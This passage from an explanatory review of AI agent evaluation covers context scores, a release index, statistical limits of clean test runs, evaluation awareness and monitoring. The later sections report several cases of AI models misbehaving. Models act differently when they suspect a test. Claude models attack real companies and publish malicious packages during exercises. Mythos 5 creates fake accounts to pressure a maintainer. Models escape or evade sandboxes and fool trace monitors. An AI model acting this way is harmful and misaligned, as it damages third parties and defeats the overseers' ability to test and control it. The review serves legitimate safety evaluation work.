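Like Bousetouane, Wang and colleagues found that context affects behaviour. In a controlled experiment, they put different kinds of fault into tool descriptions and measured how models' choice of tools changed. Faults in how a description explained the tool's function had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%). This design separates the effects of different faults. Comparing Bousetouane's three contexts can't do this, because each differs from the others in several ways.

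A change in behaviour isn't always an improvement. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) studied the files that tell coding agents about a project. Agents followed the files and did more testing and exploring, but they didn't perform significantly better. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models skills that a model had written from records of their own earlier work. Performance improved in 75% of the 150 combinations of domain, agent and skill writer, and got worse in 25%. On simulated household tasks, it got worse in 47%.

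Predicting such effects from the text is harder. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, 2026) reports some success with prompts for software requirements work, where linguistic features explained 38–42% of the variation in performance. But these were prompts to a model, and an agent's context also includes tools and any content that arrives during the run.

The largest test on agents is NVIDIA's *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026). It compared agents' runs on the same tasks with and without a given skill, using the same model, tools and grading. Over 947 pairs of runs, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.53 without the skill and 0.75 with it. The skills clearly helped, but scores for their documents didn't predict by how much. Across 62 skills, the rank correlation with the measured gain was −0.02 for a score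 based on fixed rules and −0.03 for a judge model's score. The margins of error allow at most a weak correlation, of about 0.23.

In *SkillEval*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. They compared a small language model's internal representations of good and bad skill documents, then scored new documents by which group they resembled rather than by a judge's opinion. Gains predicted from these scores correlated with the actual gains at 0.78–0.79. Five scores for different qualities, such as technical detail and advice on handling failures, all had nearly the same correlation, and combining all the scores lowered it to 0.72. This suggests that the scores were largely measuring the same thing.

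These results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of documents. Han and colleagues pooled skills chosen as good examples with skills chosen as bad ones. Kevin and colleagues took skills from real company collections and public catalogues, and most of these skills were of similar quality. The rule-based scores for their full set of 145 skills had a standard deviation of only 4.9 points out of 100. A document score may therefore detect a terrible context but be of little use for ranking two decent ones. Bousetouane's results fit this explanation. The poor context scored much lower than the structured one and led to much worse behaviour, but behaviour was no better with the hardened context, which scored slightly higher than the structured one.

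Kevin and colleagues also measured how much a skill improves an agent's performance, which is slightly different from how well the agent behaves. Even an excellent skill adds little if the agent can already do the job, so a low gain need not mean that the agent behaves badly. Han and colleagues found that the gain from a single spreadsheet skill also varied between tasks, by up to 66.7 percentage points. They ran each task only three times per condition, so some of that variation is probably due to chance, but no score based on the document alone could predict the rest.

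Document scores may be more useful for guiding repairs. When Han and colleagues had a model rewrite weak skills without seeing the scores, the average result on a set of tasks rose from 18.6% to 38.3%. When the model also saw the scores, it rose to 48.1%. The scores seemed to help, but about two thirds of the improvement came from rewriting alone.

### An index that combines four scores

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes using the context score as part of a release decision. The ProofAgent Index combines four scores from 0 to 100: *E* for behaviour under attack, *Q* for context, *C* for evidence that the agent complies with laws and policies, and *G* for governance. Governance covers matters such as whether somebody owns the agent, has approved its use, monitors it and can withdraw it. With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean:

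*index = ⁴√(E × Q × C × G)*

A geometric mean penalises one low score more than an ordinary average does. If the bank's agent scored 30 for behaviour and 90 for everything else, its ordinary average would be 75 and its index 68.4. That is still above 65, the threshold in this study for "ready with caveats". The harness therefore also caps the index at 64 if it finds a blocking fault, such as a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence. An agent needs an index of 85 and no blocking fault to count as ready.

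To test the index, Bousetouane built 12 configurations by combining two domains, three models and two contexts. The harness computed each configuration's index from 25 turns, then tested the configuration on another 10 turns with different traps. A configuration failed this test if it had a blocking failure or too many failures for its level of risk.

| Domain | Agent's model | Context | Behaviour (*E*) | Context (*Q*) | Index | Exam |
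|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Llama 3 8B | Weak | 2 | 28 | 19.81 | Fail |
| Healthcare | Llama 3 8B | Weak | 3 | 30 | 22.52 | Fail |
| Finance | Llama 3.3 70B | Weak | 50 | 38 | 52.98 | Fail |
| Healthcare | Llama 3.3 70B | Weak | 51 | 40 | 54.35 | Fail |
| Finance | Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 51 | 42 | 55.44 | Fail |
| Healthcare | Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 52 | 44 | 56.78 | Fail |
| Finance | Llama 3 8B | Strong | 48 | 78 | 69.95 | Fail |
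| Healthcare | Llama 3 8B | Strong | 52.04 | 92 | 80.00 | Fail |
| Finance | Llama 3.3 70B | Strong | 96 | 72 | 80.00 | Pass |
| Healthcare | Llama 3.3 70B | Strong | 99 | 88 | 90.63 | Pass |
| Finance | Llama 4 Maverick | Strong | 99 | 87 | 90.88 | Pass |
| Healthcare | Llama 4 Maverick | Strong | 99 | 89 | 92.17 | Pass |

Using different traps for the exam is a strength, because an agent can't pass just by handling the traps that determined its index. But the same harness judged the exam, so any bias in its judges would affect both the index and the exam results.

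The three finance configurations with strong context had context scores of 78, 72 and 87, a wider spread than one would expect when only the model was supposed to differ. If the context was the same, the judges were inconsistent by up to 15 points. If it wasn't, differences between the models' results can't be attributed to the models alone.

### How much the context changed in the larger study

Bousetouane also ran the same grid of configurations for 10,000 turns. With weak context, 65.74% of turns contained a defect, compared with 17.84% with strong context. These rates come from deliberately hostile conversations, so they aren't estimates of how often the agents would fail with ordinary customers.

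| Agent's model | Defects with weak context | Defects with strong context | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.44% | 52.13% | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.79% | 0.54% | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.98% | 0.84% | 48 |

The stronger context removed roughly the same number of defects per 100 turns from every model. This eliminated nearly all the defects in the two larger models, but it was not enough to make up for the limitations of the smallest, which still failed on more than half its turns.

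In the paper's averages, moving from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one reduced defects by 50 points, slightly more than the 48 points from improving the context, although Bousetouane describes context as the strongest effect in the study. Moving from the 70-billion model to Maverick made almost no difference. None of the three is among the best models of late 2026, so the figures for current agents could be quite different.

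The strong context also had better governance evidence than the weak context, with compliance scores rising from 55–71 to 75–92 and governance scores from 50–64 to 78–93. Most of this evidence probably didn't affect the agents' replies, because the models never read documents such as rollback plans. The better instructions, tools and reference material are more likely to have affected them. But because all these scores rose together, the experiment can't show how much each adds to a prediction of behaviour.

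### Recalculating the comparison

Bousetouane uses AUC, short for "area under the curve", to measure how well the index predicts exam results. If each configuration that failed is paired with each one that passed, AUC is the share of pairs in which the failing one had the lower index score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Eight configurations failed and four passed, so there are 8 × 4 = 32 pairs. Anyone can work out the AUC from the published scores:

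- **Behaviour alone.** The highest score among the failures is 52.04, and the lowest among the passes is 96. Every pair is in the right order, so the AUC is 32/32, or 1.00.
- **Context alone.** The six failures with weak context all scored below all four passes, which gives 24 correct pairs. The failure with a score of 78 is below three of the passes, and the failure with 92 is below none. The total is 27, and the AUC is 27/32, or 0.84.
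- **The full index.** One failure and one pass are tied at 80.00, and the other 31 pairs are in the right order. The AUC is 31.5/32, or 0.98.

The paper contains its own comparison of these predictors, and most of its figures are different.

| Predictor | Correct pairs out of 32 | AUC from the published scores | AUC printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | 32 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Context alone | 27 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
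| Geometric mean of behaviour and context | 32 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary average of all four scores | 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Index without the cap | 31.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Index with the cap | 31.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two sets of figures can't both describe these 12 configurations. The printed comparison may come from other data or contain an error, and there appears to be no later version of the paper that explains it. Bousetouane uses the printed 0.80 to argue that behaviour alone is an incomplete guide and that the other scores improve on it, but in the published scores behaviour alone is perfect and the full index does slightly worse.

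The cap of 64 makes no difference in this sample, because all six configurations with a blocking fault had an index below 57 before it was applied. It could matter for an agent that scores well overall despite a blocking fault, but the study has no such agent.

The tie between the failing healthcare agent and the passing finance agent depends on rounding. Calculated from the printed components, their indexes are 80.002 and 79.997, so the index ranks the failing agent higher and its AUC is 31/32, or 0.97. The components may be rounded too, so the true order is uncertain. The healthcare agent scored 52.04 for behaviour but 92 or 93 on the other three components, while the finance agent scored 96 for behaviour and 72 to 79 on the rest. Good context and paperwork therefore offset poor behaviour, which the index is supposed to prevent. Two of the three configurations that the index rated "ready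 with caveats" failed the exam.

The context score did worst among the six configurations with strong context, which is where the bank would most need it. It ranked the passing agent above the failing one in only three of eight pairs, and the highest context score of all belonged to an agent that failed. Most of its success came from giving low scores to the contexts that Bousetouane had made weak on purpose.

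A sample of 12 is too small to establish that behaviour scores are always perfect. The four configurations that passed were the ones with a strong context and one of the two larger models, so every result could have been predicted from context strength and model size, without a score. Behaviour scores alone ranked every pair correctly, so no other score could have improved the ranking. The sample therefore can't show that a context score adds anything, though one might still help in harder cases.

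### A study that could settle it

In these experiments, changing an agent's context often changed its behaviour, sometimes greatly. Nobody has yet shown that a context score improves predictions for a team that already runs a behavioural test. It might help with faults like the bank's two refund limits, which a short test can easily miss.

A convincing study would need many agents with contexts from real use, including plenty of decent contexts. Judges would score each context without seeing how the agent behaved. Each agent would then take a behavioural test of the usual length, followed by a much longer exam with new traps. People or fixed rules would decide which agents failed the exam, because using the same judge model for both the context scores and the exam could make the two agree.

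The main comparison would be between agents with similar behaviour scores. If those with low context scores fail the exam more often than those with high ones, the context score helps predict failure beyond what the behaviour score does. The researchers could also fit two models, one predicting exam results from the behaviour score alone and the other from both scores, then compare their accuracy on agents they hadn't used for fitting.

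This would take far more than 12 configurations. Suppose that, among agents with similar behaviour scores, 20% of those with low context scores fail, compared with 10% of those with high context scores. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Finding out which criteria matter would also require changing them one at a time. The bank could follow Kevin and colleagues, who ran each task twice and changed only whether the skill was available. It could run the same agent with and without the conflicting refund limit, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score for consistent instructions predicts the change in refund decisions better than the score for token efficiency does.

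## Whether conduct under test carries over to use

Suppose the bank's agent passes every test in a full run of the harness. The result could still mislead the bank about how the agent will treat customers, for two reasons. The tests may have been too few, or too unlike the agent's daily work, to reveal a fault. The agent may also behave differently when it classifies a conversation as a test.

### What a clean result rules out

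If the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Conversations without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that limit allows in 100,000 conversations |
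|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 26,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 470 | 0.6% | about 640 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |

Ten clean conversations therefore rule out very little. Bousetouane puts the cost of a long run on a large model at $3–5, so 3,000 conversations would cost the bank $9,000–15,000 for each version of its agent. The limits also hold only if the judge catches every failure, and they rise if it misses some.

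The upper limit on a failure rate depends on which conversations are counted. Bousetouane's June study had 470 conversations, but only ten for each configuration. If all 470 had been free of failures, the upper limit on the average failure rate across configurations would have been 0.6%, but the limit for any single configuration would still have been 26%.

Counting turns instead of conversations makes a small test look much larger. Ten conversations of 50 turns contain 500 turns, and 500 independent trials without a failure would put an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. But turns in one conversation aren't independent, because they share a customer, a story and everything the agent has already written. Suppose the agent gives in only after a kind of opening that one customer in ten uses. About 35% of the time, none of the ten test conversations would include that opening, and the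 bank would have 500 clean turns from an agent that fails with one customer in ten.

A standard correction divides the number of turns by a factor that depends on *m*, the turns per conversation, and *ρ*, the correlation between turns in the same conversation:

*effective number of turns = total turns / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

With a correlation of 0.2, the 500 turns are equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 6%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to ten, the number of conversations. The bank rarely knows the correlation, so counting conversations is safer.

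### From traps to customers

Even an exact failure rate on traps is not a failure rate in use, which also depends on how often each situation comes up:

*rate in use = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the agent fails in it)*

Suppose the bank's agent reveals card details in 20% of conversations where somebody tries a fictional story, and one customer in 10,000 tries it. That makes one leak in 50,000 conversations. If the agent also skips the identity check for 1% of routine requests, and 60% of conversations are routine, it skips 300 checks in the same 50,000 conversations. A harness that simulates only hostile users would report the leak at 20% and might never trigger the skipped checks. The leak could still be the more urgent fault, because an attacker who discovers it will keep using it.

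Test designers choose unusual situations on purpose. Five people rated each of 100 scenarios from *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a set designed to put models under pressure. The average plausibility rating was a moderate 3.86, partly because the set includes jailbreaks and social engineering, which test a model's limits rather than represent typical use.

There is also no agreed way to state how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests covers. Programmers can measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, but Huo and colleagues point out that this doesn't capture the tools an agent chooses or the path it takes through a task. Developers decide for themselves when they have tested enough, so one team's clean result is hard to compare with another's.

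### Noticing a test and acting on it

More tests would fix the sampling problem, but they wouldn't help with an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Current models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

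That figure shows only that the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not that it was sure or would have acted differently without that suspicion. It would also mean less if the model suspected the same of most of its real work.

Anthropic attempted a stricter measurement in the same model's system card, which reports its safety tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

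cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in size or in direction. The objection is a serious one, because a link to a choice could mean that the model behaved more carefully, more recklessly, or differently in some way that has no bearing on safety. What makes a test valid is that the agent acts the same way whether or not it suspects one. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask for this, and allow the model to mention its suspicion.

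If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a harness can greatly understate how often it fails in use. Suppose an agent recognises 96% of its tests, never fails in those, and fails in 10% of the rest. The harness will measure a failure rate of 0.4% on average, and a run of 470 test conversations will contain no failures about 15% of the time. If customers' conversations never look like tests to the agent, it will fail in 10% of them. But if the agent fails equally often whether or not it recognises a test, recognising tests doesn't bias the measurement.

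*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several studies of whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. When Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, but this is only a correlation. Awareness can therefore affect conduct, but no single correction can be applied to every model's score.

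A trace that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model didn't notice one. The same paper describes a model trained to add type hints (labels that state what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when it took its task to be an evaluation. It sometimes added the hints without mentioning a test. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down than they used to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the UK institute's report, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

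### Making a harness look like ordinary work

An agent may recognise a test from the test environment or from the task itself. A bank can fix flaws in the environment, such as a database in which every account was opened on the same day. But a more realistic environment won't disguise a task that looks like a test, such as a request for card numbers from a customer who claims to be a branch manager.

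*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a method by Souly and colleagues to separate these causes. An auditor model takes a harmless conversation from real use and recreates it in the test environment. Since the task is ordinary, any suspicion must come from the environment.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures realism by collecting traces from real deployments and running test scenarios through both the standard version of Petri and an improved one. A model then sees a pair of traces and has to decide, with an explanation, which is more likely to come from an evaluation. If it is right only half the time, it can't tell them apart. This method can detect recognition that a model wouldn't have mentioned, but it may overstate the problem, because a model that can pick out the test when asked may not have been thinking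 about whether it was being tested while it worked.

The clearest reported effect on conduct comes from Gram, a harness similar to Petri for agents built on Google's Gemini. More realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. This is the opposite of the bank's concern in fault 5, that the agent behaves well in tests and badly in use. One explanation is that artificial scenarios partly caused the earlier sabotage by encouraging it. But the tests changed both realism and nudging, so they don't show the effect of realism alone. The sampling problem also applies here, because distinguishing a rate near zero from zero takes many runs.

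### When real systems look like part of the test

In 2026, models also made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet.

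In one exercise, a fictional company shared a name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it.

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness than of the models, which had apparently believed the prompt. In September, it withdrew much of that defence, added a fourth incident, and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. After rerunning parts of the traces with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task.

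The reruns with Opus 4.7 are among the few published experiments that vary how real a situation looks and measure the effect on an agent's actions. They also varied how clear it was that the agent lacked permission.

| What the researchers added | Any action against the real company | Scans, changes or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
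| A notice in the system's output forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already recognised this. When the researchers asked, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time, but also that it had authority to enter the system 75% of the time. What mattered was permission. (The percentages fit 48 reruns of each version. If that is the number, the 0% is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and all the reruns branch off one conversation.)

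Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then simulated an exercise of this kind with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably inflated because its automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour. It adds that nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in use.

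Researchers disagree about how to count a harmful act by a model that correctly believes it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating such an act as important evidence of a fault. They investigated a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets weren't real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

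Their recommendation seems right for Mythos 5, which used the same excuse on the real internet. An agent that is safe only when it judges its surroundings correctly will eventually misjudge them. The case is less clear for the newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether those models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic has shown that additional alignment training reduces biased reasoning, but it measured this in simulations too, so the result can't settle the dispute.

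The incidents also show how little a few runs can establish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK institute's exercise, which deliberately allowed internet access. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

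### Containment and honest instructions

A harness that can reach real systems can harm real people, so testers have to check its containment as carefully as its traps. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The bank's test agent should have a refund tool that writes to a test ledger and an email tool that can't reach customers. Before each round of tests, testers should try to reach the live systems from inside the harness, because instructions in the prompt don't block access to them.

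Correct settings may not be enough to contain a model. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Searching transcripts after a test is slower and less reliable. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, and a later scan covered 481 million.

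The tester also has to tell the agent the truth. If the tester says there is no internet connection and the agent finds one, it is hard to tell whether the agent's next action reflects a bad disposition or the false information. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to form a view, and its researchers sometimes disagreed. The company also thinks its models might never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope.

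The agent also needs a way to report that it can't complete the task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's machine. UK AISI describes another exercise that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

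Honesty and realism can conflict. If the bank tells its agent that the customers are simulated, the agent knows it is being tested, but telling it that they are real would be a lie. The harness can avoid both problems by using the agent's normal instructions, which don't say whether the customers are real, and tools that work as described. The simulated customers are still fictional, but real customers can mislead the agent too. The operator's instructions are different because the agent should always be able to rely on them.

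### What outside reviewers made of one company's evidence

Anthropic has far more resources than the bank, but its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. The tests left out the conditions that mattered, because they never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its scope.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its claim that unknown severe misalignment is unlikely to pervade the models relies partly on alignment tests. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

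Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

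The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They accepted the report's conclusion but found the evidence from tests weak. The bank can make the same distinction. If the refund tool rejects anything above $100, the bank can be fairly sure that no single refund will exceed that amount, even if it has learned little about how the agent behaves.

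### Testing on real conversations

Practitioners respond to these problems by moving tests closer to real use, for example by replaying real conversations. The bank removes customers' personal details, gives the new version of the agent the first part of an old conversation, and examines what it does next. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes two systems of this kind. In one, the new model continues real conversations, and the model suspects a test about as often as it does in production. The other, called LURE, replays a real agent's run and adds a test request at the end.

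Replaying recorded conversations gives the bank an authentic mix of requests, including dull ones that no attacker would write. But once the new agent replies differently, the rest of the recording stops making sense. If the old version asked for a date of birth and the new one asks for a postcode, the customer's recorded answer is useless. Anthropic also cautions that when a model continues another model's run for one turn, the result may not reflect what it would have done had it handled the run from the start. Replay also leaves out attacks that nobody has tried yet.

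The bank can instead run the new agent on live messages in what engineers call shadow mode. The existing service answers the customer, while the new agent receives a copy of each message and proposes replies and tool calls, which the software records but doesn't carry out. This is a strong test for fault 5 because the customer is real and has no reason to behave like a tester. The auditor can check whether the agent proposes to verify the customer's identity before it proposes to open the account.

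Conversations with different customers are also closer to independent than turns within one conversation. If 3,000 of them produce no skipped check, the upper limit on the rate of skipped checks is 0.1% for the bank's actual mix of customers in that period. The limit is little help in judging rare attacks, which may not appear among the 3,000.

Blocking the agent's actions causes a problem after the first step. An agent that tries to view an account needs the account's contents to continue. The bank can let it read real records, with suitable protection for the data, and block only the actions that change something. But when the agent proposes a refund, the software must return an error, an invented success or nothing. An error changes what the agent does next. In Anthropic's limited experiments with a filter that refuses dangerous actions, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company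 after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. An invented success keeps the agent going, but the customer is talking to the existing service and may write something that contradicts the invented result. The agent could also notice that its actions have no effect and begin to suspect a test.

Staged release removes these artificial features. The bank might give the new agent 1% of its customers and let it refund at most $20, then raise both limits if nothing goes wrong. The agent's actions have real results and customers respond to them, so faults that depend on a long exchange can appear.

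The drawback of a staged release is that some customers suffer any failures, and a small stage is likely to miss rare ones. If the bank has 100,000 conversations a month, a 1% stage covers 1,000. A month with no failures puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow about 300 failures a month after full release. The first stage also tests a different situation from the last. People have little reason to trick an agent out of $20, so attackers may not appear until the dollar limit rises.

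Monitoring after release covers every conversation and continues for as long as the agent is in use, which helps when customers or attackers change their habits. But monitors can fail too. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the 2026 incidents, the new ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews traces afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half, which is a good reason to review actions separately from the reasoning.

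The UK institute still considers monitoring useful but expects it to become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In one simulated test, Mythos 5.2 left the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it left undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards.

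The bank needs only the fixed rule from its trace audits to detect the skipped identity checks. At 1,000 conversations a day and a skip rate of 1%, the rule would probably raise an alarm within hours, after one customer's account had been exposed. The bank could prevent that exposure by locking the account tool until the identity check has succeeded.
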